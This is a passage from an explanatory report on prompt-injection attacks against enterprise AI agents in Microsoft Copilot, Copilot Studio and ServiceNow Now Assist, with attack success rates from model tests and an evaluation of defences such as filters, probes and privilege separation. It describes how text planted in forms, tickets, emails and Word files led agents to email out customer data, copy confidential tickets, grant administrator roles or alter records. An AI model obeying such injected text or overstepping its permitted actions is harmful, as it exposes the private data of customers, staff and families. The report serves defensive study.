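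Reddy and Gujral, of George Washington University, published their case study of EchoLeak in November 2025, five months after Aim Labs published its report. They credit Aim Labs with the discovery, but their paper is easy to mistake for the original report because it describes the attack in detail and its title calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The product was real, but the only known attack on it was a test by researchers.

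They also write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak, which is an overstatement. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". Ravia argues more narrowly, and more convincingly, that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or file, or severely limited what data could leave. With EchoLeak, the user only had to ask an ordinary question about something else.

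### ShareLeak: a comment that an agent acted on

*Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), a VentureBeat article reposted on diyhaven858.wasmer.app, gives the fullest account of ShareLeak. Capsule tested an agent that processed SharePoint form submissions. The agent could read customer data in SharePoint lists and send email through Outlook.

Capsule entered its text in a comments field open to the public. Copilot Studio combined the comment with the agent's instructions without sanitising it, and the agent followed the comment, looking up customer data and emailing it to an address outside the organisation. CSO lists the data at risk as personal information, customer records, workflow details and free-text business notes. The notes could contain confidential remarks that an employee never expected an outsider to read.

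Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious during the test, but the agent still emailed the data out. Such an alert may help an organisation investigate afterwards, but it doesn't stop the email. Data loss prevention software, which checks outgoing material for confidential content, did not react. The agent had used an Outlook function that the organisation had given it, so the system treated the email as authorised.

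Zenity had demonstrated a similar attack on Copilot Studio in July 2025. It built a replica of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had created, then sent the replica an email containing instructions. The replica replied with customer data, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025). The article says many security companies' reports exaggerate, but describes this one as sobering.

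### Whether the repair worked

Capsule found ShareLeak on 24 November 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and released a patch on 15 January 2026, three months before Capsule published its findings. Reports disagree about whether data could still leak after the patch.

Claw Times says that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration" and cites VentureBeat. The headline of the reposted VentureBeat article could give this impression, but its text describes data leaving during Capsule's testing and mentions no test of the patched product. The article also advises customers to search for signs of an attack between 24 November and 15 January, which would make little sense if the attack still worked after that.

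Microsoft also describes the flaw as repaired. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), which reproduces fields from Microsoft's advisory, lists an "official fix" and no exploitation. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the record Microsoft filed in the public CVE catalogue, mentions no second repair, although Microsoft updated it on 1 April. Both entries rely on Microsoft's statements and not on independent testing, so they cannot by themselves establish that the repair worked.

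Claw Times probably misread the headline, since it also calls the patch four months old when it was three. But Claw Times also attributes to VentureBeat a statement that Salesforce had made human confirmation the default for emails after PipeLeak, and the reposted copy doesn't include that either. VentureBeat may have revised its article after the repost, and a later version could have said more about Microsoft's patch too.

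The suggested search period is too short because it starts on 24 November, when Capsule found the flaw, which already existed by then. An organisation checking whether anyone had exploited the flaw would do better to search from the day it first connected an agent to the form.

### Why the form is closer to a school's own

An EchoLeak-style email could easily reach a school office, since parents write to it every day, but it would affect an answer only if Copilot's search selected it. A form agent, by contrast, reads every submission. The institution also designs the form, invites people to write in it, and decides what the agent may do with what they write.

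For example, a university might publish a form for visitors to its open day. A visitor types, "Is there step-free access to the chemistry labs? I booked for the morning." The agent looks up the booking, checks the building information and emails a reply. To do this, it needs to read the list of bookings and email people outside the university, the same kinds of privileges as in ShareLeak. The list would contain other visitors' names and perhaps their access needs.

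VentureBeat advises organisations to let such agents send email only to their own staff. This would suit an agent that forwards complaints to the right office, but the open day agent has to answer the public. The university would instead have to limit what the agent could look up, or have an employee check each reply.

The registrar in the school office asks a question and at least glances at the answer, but nobody does this when an agent starts work whenever a form arrives. The MITRE record accordingly rates ShareLeak as requiring no user action. If the agent emailed a list of bookings to a stranger, the university might have no reason to check its outgoing mail until somebody complained.

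A school that built its own absence agent in Copilot Studio would also have to come up with limits like those in Arbor's Auto Absence, such as staff approval of each record.

### What a CVE number adds

EchoLeak is tracked as CVE-2025-32711 and ShareLeak as CVE-2026-21520. Capsule called Microsoft's decision to issue a CVE for ShareLeak "highly unusual". VentureBeat points out that EchoLeak already had one, but EchoLeak affected a finished assistant rather than a platform for building agents.

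A platform's vendor can easily blame the customer for a leak like ShareLeak. The customer had connected the form to the agent and given the agent access to data and email, so Microsoft could have called the leak a configuration problem, as Capsule says Salesforce did with PipeLeak. By filing a CVE record, Microsoft accepted that its product had a flaw to repair. The record also gives security teams a severity score and a date.

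The record available to customers in January describes the flaw only as letting an attacker without a login view sensitive information in Copilot Studio over a network. It doesn't mention prompts, forms, SharePoint or email, so an office manager who had built a form agent could not have recognised the danger from it. Capsule's description came out three months later. EchoLeak's record is slightly more helpful because it uses the phrase "AI command injection", according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

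The catalogue also classifies ShareLeak as a failure to neutralise "special elements" in a command. That description fits SQL injection much better than an injection written as a plain English comment. Someone who knew only the classification might expect a complete fix, which is the mistake David C warns about.

Severity scores can also mislead, because the gap between EchoLeak and ShareLeak depends on who did the scoring. EchoLeak is usually scored 9.3 out of 10 and ShareLeak 7.5, but Intruder also lists a 7.5 for EchoLeak. The ratings behind that score are identical to those behind ShareLeak's: a remote attacker, no login, no action by the user, and a serious loss of confidentiality.

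A CVE number suits a flaw that can be fully repaired. If a model can still treat data as instructions after a repair, it may be open to a new attack.

### Copilot flaws published since

Researchers published several more attacks on Copilot products during 2026, some of which needed the user to click a link. *SearchLeak* (2026), published in June by the data security company Varonis, describes how one click could expose emails, private files and login codes. Varonis called the flaw critical. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave it a CVE number but scored it 6.5, a medium rating, partly because the user had to click. The Cloud Security Alliance describes Reprompt, another one-click attack, which Microsoft has also patched. Both attacks began with a link rather than text in a stored record, so they are less relevant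 to a school's forms.

*Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reports a flaw in an agent that could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain images from outside websites, and opening such a message could send data to an attacker. The case shows a limit of VentureBeat's advice on email, because a message that never leaves the organisation can still leak data when somebody reads it.

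*Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, July 2026) describes an attack that changed records instead of stealing them. Hidden instructions in a Word document made Microsoft 365 Copilot alter figures in a report and copy the instructions into the finished file. The new file could then affect the next document produced from it. Microsoft had released two fixes, but they had not closed the underlying flaw.

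This would be awkward for a school, where students hand in Word documents and staff write reports from them. The copying also complicates the access controls that Reddy and Gujral propose. If Copilot copies a student's hidden text into a teacher's report, software that judges text by the file's author would trust it because the author is a member of staff.

The newest disclosure comes from the team that found EchoLeak, now Cato AI Labs, part of the security company Cato Networks. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) described three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each again started with an email that the user never had to open, and took effect when the user made an ordinary request. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the data could leave through an image, a link in a saved file, or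 code. The code route got past Microsoft's documented block on outgoing connections.

Microsoft fixed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) concludes that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, and a few successful attacks don't show how many others Microsoft's defences now stop. But the criticism is fair on the main point. EchoLeak's success could have been due to the age of GPT-4, the model it ran on, but eighteen months later an unread email could still direct Copilot to its user's confidential data.

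## ServiceNow: a ticket read by a more privileged colleague

The attacks on Salesforce and Microsoft Copilot began with text from outsiders, but staff write much of the free text in a record system. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published a ServiceNow test in which the malicious text came from a user inside the organisation. Employees use ServiceNow to file requests, such as a ticket about a broken laptop, for other staff to deal with. ServiceNow's AI product, Now Assist, includes agents that read these tickets and act on them.

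AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello filed a ticket from an account with few privileges. When an administrator's account later set an agent to work on that ticket, the software copied into it text from another ticket that the first account could not open. ServiceNow replied that its product was working as intended.

### How one agent finds another

Each Now Assist agent has its own job and tools. One might summarise tickets, for example, and another might edit records. According to ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents*, an agent that can't finish a task alone can get help from a component called the Orchestrator. The Orchestrator looks for the most suitable other agent, and a second component hands over the work. AppOmni calls this agent discovery.

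This feature is useful. Suppose a teaching assistant files a ticket: "The projector in Room 12 keeps cutting out. Last term's ticket has the serial number." The IT manager asks Now Assist to sort the ticket and fill in the serial number. The agent that sorts tickets can't edit them, so the Orchestrator brings in one that can. The manager gets the job done without knowing that two agents were involved.

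According to AppOmni, discovery depended on three settings, and all of them allowed it by default. The language model had to support discovery, and both models that customers could choose as their default did. The agents had to belong to the same team, and ServiceNow's software automatically grouped them when a customer made them available in the same chat channel, "often without users realizing it". Each agent also had to be marked as discoverable, which happened when the customer published it.

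These settings make it hard to tell from an agent's own tools whether it is safe to use on text from anybody. An agent that only reads and summarises tickets could do no worse alone than give a false answer, but if text in a ticket redirects it, it can pass the new task to any agent on its team. If one of those agents can edit records or send email, a request for a summary can end in a changed record or an email.

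### What Costello showed

Costello set up several agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. The two that mattered came ready-made from ServiceNow. One read and summarised IT tickets. The other, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update tickets and many related kinds of record.

Costello then created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and used that account to file a ticket with instructions in the description field. When the administrator's account triggered the first agent, it followed the instructions in the description, using the Record Management agent's tools for what it could not do itself. The low-privileged user could then open the ticket and read the confidential text in it.

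By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who starts them, so both agents had the administrator's access. The attack is another confused deputy problem, and AppOmni calls it "second-order" prompt injection, its term for indirect prompt injection. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* misleadingly describes malicious low-privileged agents recruiting more powerful ones. The agents were ordinary products, and the person who wrote the ticket had few privileges.

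Unlike the Supabase assistant, whose account was exempt from access rules, ServiceNow's agents were bound by the rules for the person asking. Those rules gave little protection here because that person was an administrator.

The stolen text also never left ServiceNow. It was copied from a ticket the attacker could not read to one the attacker could, so a control like Salesforce's Trusted URLs would have had nothing to block. The access rule on the original ticket still worked, but it did not apply to the copy.

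AppOmni reports two more serious results in much less detail. In some tests, more complicated text led an agent to give a user the administrator role. On a system with outgoing email set up, Costello could also send information out by email.

### What the test left open

ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout the test but did not stop the attack. AppOmni does not say how this protection works or whether it raised an alert, so the reason it failed is unclear. AppOmni also does not name the model it used or say how many attempts it needed.

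The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue of AI agents, classes AppOmni's finding as risk research, not an incident. Its researchers found no published safety evaluations or outside testing of ServiceNow's agents, which leaves AppOmni's tests as the main public evidence. ServiceNow has since upgraded its default models, to GPT-5.4 among others, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the tests on them.

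The report is also unclear about how much of the attack would have worked on an untouched installation. AppOmni says such attacks succeed only when an agent's tools run autonomously, without asking the user to approve each action. Autonomous mode was not one of the three default settings. Costello mentions in a later AppOmni report that the Record Management agent's tool for creating records asked for approval. The November test needed the tool for updating records, and AppOmni does not say whether ServiceNow shipped that tool in autonomous mode or Costello changed it. If Costello changed it, a customer would also have had to turn off the approval requirement for the attack to work.

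An attacker on the staff takes a larger risk than a stranger filling in a sales form, because the ticket shows which account filed it. This might deter an employee, but not someone who has stolen an employee's password. The agent's logs would be less helpful to an investigator than the ticket. ServiceNow says they name the agent and the person who approved the action, but in this attack neither would have written the instructions.

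### ServiceNow's reply and the advice to customers

Costello contacted ServiceNow's security team, which confirmed that this behavior was intentional. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the company then updated its documentation to explain the risks of these settings more clearly. The public account of this exchange comes mainly from AppOmni.

AppOmni first recommends running any tool that can change records or send email in supervised mode, so the user sees each action before it happens. A separate system setting can override this and make all of an agent's tools autonomous if any one of them is. The Hacker News lists disabling that setting as a remedy, but AppOmni says it is off by default, so most customers only need to check that nobody has turned it on.

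AppOmni also advises customers to divide their agents into small teams, each with only the agents needed for one task. An agent that reads tickets then couldn't enlist one that edits unrelated records. AppOmni acknowledges that this limits the damage but doesn't remove the risk, since a redirected agent can still use the other agents on its team. This is still probably the best of the recommendations, because it works however an attacker words the ticket and doesn't depend on a busy administrator reading every request for approval.

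The last recommendation is to monitor agents for actions that don't fit the original request, such as editing a record when the user asked for a summary. AppOmni had a commercial reason to recommend this, because on 19 November 2025 it announced AgentGuard, a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents and blocks prompt injection (AppOmni, 2025). The report on Costello's test promotes AgentGuard repeatedly. The other recommendations use settings customers already had.

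### What ServiceNow has changed since

The most relevant change is role masking, which limits how much of a user's access an agent inherits. In ServiceNow, a role is a bundle of permissions, such as those of an administrator or an IT support worker. The person who builds an agent lists the roles it may use, and the agent receives only those the user also holds. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that the December 2025 release made role masking a required setting.

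ServiceNow's documentation page *Role masking in Now Assist AI agents* is dated 4 November 2025, about two weeks before AppOmni announced AgentGuard. Costello had found the problem earlier that year, so the research could still have influenced this change, but neither company says that it did.

Role masking would probably help most against the worst result in Costello's tests. An agent that summarises tickets does not need the administrator role, and without that role it should not be able to make anyone else an administrator. Role masking might do less to stop an agent from copying one ticket into another, because the agent needs a role that can read tickets, and that role may well give it access to confidential ones too.

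It also matters whether the limit passes from one agent to the next. Chen explains that restrictions on a workflow, a planned sequence of agents, carry over to the agents in it, but does not cover agent discovery, which works outside such workflows. If an enlisted agent started again from the administrator's roles, limited only by its own list, a strict list for the reading agent would give little protection.

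ServiceNow has also tightened the rules on who may start an agent. New installations of its Australia release refuse everyone unless the customer has set a rule allowing them, according to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026. Customers who upgrade from an older release have to opt in. The tighter rules are sensible, but they would not have stopped Costello, because the administrator was entitled to use the agents. ServiceNow warns customers that the rules determine who can start an agent, not what the agent can do afterwards.

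ServiceNow removed the Record Management agent after Costello reported a different flaw in October 2025, which let an outsider impersonate any user by supplying that person's email address. An attacker posing as the administrator could also give the approval required in supervised mode. The exact set-up in the November test no longer exists, but AppOmni points out that customers can build equally powerful agents.

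Making an agent available to a ServiceNow chat assistant still seems to make it discoverable there, as it did in 2025. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer*, updated in March 2026, describes a switch for making an agent discoverable and gives instructions for choosing the chat assistants in which it "becomes discoverable".

### Whether an unsafe default is a flaw

ServiceNow can reasonably argue that its software contained no bug. Agents are designed to find one another, and the company advertises the feature. The access rules correctly blocked the low-privileged user and allowed the administrator. Customers could have separated the agents or required approval. Costello partly agrees, telling The Hacker News that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default options.

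AppOmni nevertheless calls these settings misconfigurations, although they are defaults that the customer never changed. To see the danger, an administrator would have had to know that agents could enlist one another, that publishing two of them in one channel put them on the same team, and that text in a ticket could redirect them. AppOmni says that most users and even administrators don't know that the components behind discovery exist. A customer who accepted the defaults and left the injection protection on had some reason to think the system was safe.

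Vendors disagree about which of these problems are flaws in their products. Salesforce treated PipeLeak as a matter of configuration, whereas Microsoft accepted ShareLeak as a flaw. ServiceNow fixed one of Costello's two findings, the impersonation flaw, within a week of the report, but responded to the other, agent discovery, by changing the documentation. The impersonation flaw has an entry in the public CVE catalogue, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026).

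Some of that difference is justified, because nobody could have intended an email address to work as a password. But TechInformed notes that the impersonation flaw's catalogue entry lists it under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". That phrase also describes an agent that has an administrator's full access while it summarises a ticket.

ServiceNow's own experience suggests how easily people give an agent too much access. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company's chief technology officer, Pat Casey, told an interviewer about a 2025 internal security test in which testers got an agent built for routine personnel requests to change employees' salaries. The agent was not supposed to use the function that changed salaries, but nothing prevented it. This second-hand account doesn't say whether the testers typed their instructions directly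 or left them in a record. Either way, a school's IT office is unlikely to set permissions more carefully than the company that makes the platform.

The automatic grouping is therefore best seen as a flaw in the product. "Working as intended" means only that the code followed the design, and Costello's complaint was about the design itself. ServiceNow could have fixed it for every customer by making new agents undiscoverable by default, whereas a warning in the documentation helps only the customers who read it. Customers still bear some responsibility for giving administrators a powerful agent, and they would bear more if they had also turned off approval for its tools.

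## How often injected text works, and what filters and training change

AppOmni and Blue41 showed that injected text can work but did not say how many attempts they needed. A school choosing an assistant also needs to know how often such attacks succeed. AI developers measure this as the attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the model followed the injected instructions. For one leading model of late 2026, the rate was 0.1% in one test and 57% in another, so the figure means little without the details of the test.

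### Results for recent models

The broadest comparison comes from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, describe one of these competitions. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from the entries that tended to work on several models, and used them to build a benchmark of 37 scenarios. The attacks are meant to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as sending out private data, deleting files or moving money.

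Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that a single attack succeeded against the model 0.1% of the time. An attacker had a 0.7% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 1.0% chance in 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 4.8% against Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. For most of the rest, it was between 24% and 53%.

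Anthropic has a stake in this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests, and the conditions did not obviously favour Claude. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special safeguards against prompt injection, while other companies' models may have had theirs switched on.

Anthropic has since released two newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its system card has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists among the topics of a review.

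OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections in its own tests (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About 2.9% succeeded, compared with 0.01% of direct injections, in which the user types the attack. In August, the success rates of indirect injections against three versions of GPT-5.6 were between 2.94% and 3.77%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product. The results also can't be compared with Gray Swan's figures, because the attacks were different.

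The security company PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of office tasks, is the only known benchmark in which attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, part of Google's newest generation of models. If so, Carbon's resistance in every other known test is impressive, but it did not extend to this harder one.

In Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.0% of the time in tasks that use tool calls, even with 15 attempts. This is probably the most relevant figure for a registrar's assistant. Most of the model's failures came in tasks where it operates a computer through the screen. The result is encouraging, but a school's supplier may use a different or cheaper model. The benchmark also tests for harmful actions, so it is weak evidence about how often injected text leads to false answers.

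### What a trained attacker achieved

Anthropic also reports results from Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, because a model that resists a fixed list of attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the newer ones. Anthropic's own browser test used attacks developed against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7.

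The table gives the results for Fable 5.1. "Probes" are detectors that check what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, the safeguards also checked the model's actions.

| Task | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts without probes | Scenarios broken without probes | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
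| Coding, original Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Anthropic points out that Shade has advantages that a real attacker usually lacks. It practised on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, whereas an outsider rarely knows how the target has set up its assistant and risks discovery with every attempt. A parent writing an absence note certainly faces both limits. The coding results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a school, but they show how much the success rate depends on the attacker.

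A good score can quickly go out of date. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test, VentureBeat reported. By September, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 91% of its coding attempts against Opus 5, a later model. The attacker had probably improved, since Opus 5 is unlikely to have been that much weaker than Opus 4.6.

### From one attempt to a hundred

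A low success rate offers less protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%.

An attacker might not need to write 100 notes, because an assistant may read the same stored note many times. If a registrar's weekly summary included one malicious note for 40 weeks, the same calculation would give a 33% chance of success.

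Real attempts are not independent, because the same note read by the same model in answer to the same question will usually have a similar effect each time. An average rate of 1% could mean that every school's assistant fails once in 100 readings, or that one school's assistant in 100 fails every time and the others never do. In the second case, an attacker who sent 100 notes to one school would still have only a 1% chance of success.

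Test results fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63% with 100. (The last figure matches the 63% calculated above only by coincidence.) If the attempts had been independent, the figures would have been about 38% with 10 and 99% with 100. The simple formula is fairly accurate for a few attempts but greatly overestimates the success rate for many, because almost all attacks fail in some scenarios.

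Opus 5 is a more extreme example. In the test of operating a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in 5 of 2,800 attempts, and all five successes came in one of the 14 scenarios. If successes had been equally likely in every scenario, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 38,000. The average of 0.18% describes none of the scenarios well, because one had a weakness that Shade could use repeatedly and Shade found none in the other 13.

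An attacker who sees the assistant's replies can also learn from failed attempts, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to work than the first. A parent who submits an absence note rarely sees what the assistant tells the registrar, which makes learning this way difficult. But the parent may be able to practise on a similar chatbot at home, as students can with automated graders.

Results are also correlated across schools that buy the same product, because a wording that works on one school's assistant will probably work on many others with the same model and settings. For a supplier with thousands of schools, a 1% average success rate could therefore hide a small chance of a very large failure.

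### Marking untrusted text

The easiest defence is to mark the parts of the prompt that came from outsiders. The software can put a marker before and after each note it fetches from a free-text field. Developers can generate a new random marker for each prompt, so that a note's author can't imitate the closing one. They tell the model to treat everything between the markers as material to work on and never as an instruction. Some also repeat the user's request after the records, so that the last instruction in the prompt comes from the user. Supabase's warnings around query results are a version of this defence.

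Marking rarely does harm because it deletes nothing, but the model may ignore the markers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* that attack success rates can exceed 40% for defences that only add text to the prompt. In their own tests, the best such defence, which repeats the user's request after the data, let through 22.8% of attacks on average. Newer models may be less likely to ignore markers. Protective instructions also gave mixed results in the grading experiments.

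*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) suggests that models make some use of clues about where text came from. It reports 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing injections. When the models received a page as plain text, some smaller ones followed the injected instruction in up to 8% of trials. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure.

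A developer could apply this to school records by giving the model each note with its field name and author instead of running the notes together. This might help less than it does on the web, because a request in an absence note doesn't look out of place. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that visitors never see, such as code comments, where an instruction does look out of place once the page's structure is visible.

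### Removing or flagging instructions

Wang and colleagues' DataFilter, published in October 2025, is a small language model that removes injected instructions and passes on the rest. It works in three steps:

1. The software sends DataFilter the user's request and the text it has fetched.
2. DataFilter writes out a copy of the text without any instructions that seem malicious or irrelevant to the request.
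3. The main model receives the original request and the cleaned copy.

The researchers trained DataFilter on examples of text with and without injections, each paired with the correct cleaned version. They also gave it the user's request, because deleting every command would delete useful information. An email listing tasks for the week, for instance, is mostly commands, but a user who asks for a summary needs them. Similarly, if the registrar asked for a summary of families' messages, a filter given that instruction could keep the request for Maya's maths sheet.

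DataFilter reduced the average attack success rate on three benchmarks from over 40% to 2.2% and lowered scores on ordinary tasks by about 1%. With the best competing filter in the study, 5.9% of attacks succeeded and those scores fell by 4.1%. DataFilter also removed injections unlike those in its training data. The researchers did not test it against text that a program had repeatedly refined to get past it, and they considered such attacks harder to mount on commercial models.

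The researchers measured the 1% loss on general tasks, not on school notes, which contain many more requests, so the loss could be larger there. If a parent wrote, "Please don't let anyone except me collect Maya today," and the filter deleted that sentence, the registrar would get a fluent summary without it and have no reason to open the note. A school could reduce this risk by having the filter leave suspicious notes unedited and flag them for a person to read.

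Flagging also produces false alarms. If a school received 20,000 notes a year and the filter wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones, staff would have about 200 harmless notes to check, with perhaps one malicious note among them, or none. After a few months, staff would probably stop reading the flagged notes carefully. A supplier that blocked flagged notes would save staff the work but hide genuine messages from the assistant. Wang and colleagues likewise found that detectors that reject suspicious text tend to reject too much when there is no attack.

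Anthropic's probes also flag text rather than rewrite it. In the harder coding test, they reduced the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but Shade still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes. Against Opus 5, they reduced the share from 91% to 18%, but Shade broke all 40 scenarios with or without them. Probes are therefore much more useful against an attacker who gets one or two attempts than against one who gets 200. Microsoft's classifier likewise failed against the patient researchers who found EchoLeak.

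The best result came from combining probes with a separate check that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. With both on, none of the 1,100 attempts in the browser test succeeded against Fable 5.1. This check examines what the model is about to do, so it may stop an attack even if the probes miss the malicious text. It would not prevent a false answer that involves no tool call.

A filter against one kind of misuse can also make a system more vulnerable to another, by passing requests to a model that is easier to redirect. Anthropic uses another classifier to stop people from using Fable for hacking, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the requests it flags. In the first coding test, this happened to 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and every successful attack was on the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself and resisted every attack in them. It might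 not have resisted the attacks in the diverted requests, since the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous ones. A school that asks its supplier which model it uses should also ask which model answers the requests that the first one doesn't.

### Training the model to ignore injected instructions

Developers can also train the model to resist injected instructions. They give it a task along with material that contains an injected instruction. If it completes the task and ignores the instruction, they reward it, meaning they adjust the model to make similar responses more likely. They repeat this with many tasks and kinds of injection. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Anthropic doing this with simulated web content and rewarding Claude for recognising and refusing malicious instructions.

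The training needs a steady supply of new attacks, because a model that has seen only old ones may learn to recognise their wording and little else. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models already did so well on common tests that the tests were no longer informative, and that existing methods found weaknesses too slowly. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models, through self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model improve by competing.

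After this work, only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic. Indirect attacks on the same model succeeded 3.77% of the time, so instructions hidden in fetched material still seem harder to defend against.

Anthropic's models have become considerably more resistant to prompt injection. In Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark, the chance of a successful attack within 10 attempts fell from 4.9% for Claude Fable 5 to 0.7% for Fable 5.1. The drop looks even larger over a longer period. In February, VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, and in September the rate in Anthropic's similar test of Fable 5.1 was 0.07%. Better training is the most plausible explanation for much of this improvement, since Anthropic measured both rates without its extra safeguards, but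 the tests may have changed in between, and the models differ in much more than their training against injection.

Training can leave a model almost as useful as before if developers do it well, according to Wang and colleagues. But only someone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can train it this way, so a school's supplier that rents a commercial model has to rely on the developer's work. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major developer yet offered a secure model. The 2026 results make that judgement look too harsh for ordinary attacks, although Shade's results show why a supplier should not depend on training alone.

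All three defences become less reliable when attackers adapt to them, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the most advanced attackers can break every existing defence.

### Injected text outside research

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. They added results from two search engines for internet-connected computers, then checked the matches using automatic grouping and manual review. Of the 31,206 matches, 15,387 were real injections, found on about 11,700 pages. The rest were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

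Few of these injections look like attempts to steal anything. The researchers classed about 4,000 as attempts to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 as ways to identify AI visitors, and 1,500 as attempts to improve somebody's reputation. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. The most common template is a request for random numbers, and none of the ten most common is a request for private data. Many website owners seem to be trying to annoy or expose the AI programs that read their pages.

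There is much less evidence that criminals have used injected text against record systems, and several of the attacks on Salesforce, Supabase and Microsoft products have no known victims.

The web study is a poor guide to how often people put injections in private records. It searched only publicly accessible material, which excludes school databases. In its main web sample, site owners had placed about 81% of the injections, and only 1.8% came from users, for example in comments. But users write almost all the text in a school's absence notes.

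The motives also differ. Job applicants expect a machine to read what they write and have something to gain if it follows their instructions. At least 1% of résumés on hireEZ contained injections, compared with about eight in every million web addresses in the main sample. The methods were too different for an exact comparison, but the gap is more than a thousandfold. Most parents don't expect a machine to read their message when they report a temperature, though this could change if schools tell families that an AI system does.

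A school or its supplier could search its own notes much as Khodayari and colleagues searched the web. The search would need few resources, and a person could check the matches in context. But it would find only familiar wording, and would probably miss text that looks as ordinary as Blue41's payment description.

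## Keeping the model that reads records away from the tools

Markers, filters and training make a model less likely to follow an injected instruction. Privilege separation is designed for the cases where the model follows one anyway. In its usual form, the model that reads the untrusted text has no tools, and a second model controls the tools without ever seeing that text.

Filters do much worse once attackers adapt to them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with a program that rewrote its injections over six rounds, using only the success rates of earlier versions. When the assistant ran on GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter and from 0% to 28% against another filter, PIGuard. The most effective defence overall was CaMeL, a form of privilege separation that Google DeepMind published in 2025, but it also reduced the assistant's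 usefulness more than any other defence on four of the five models.

### Willison's two models

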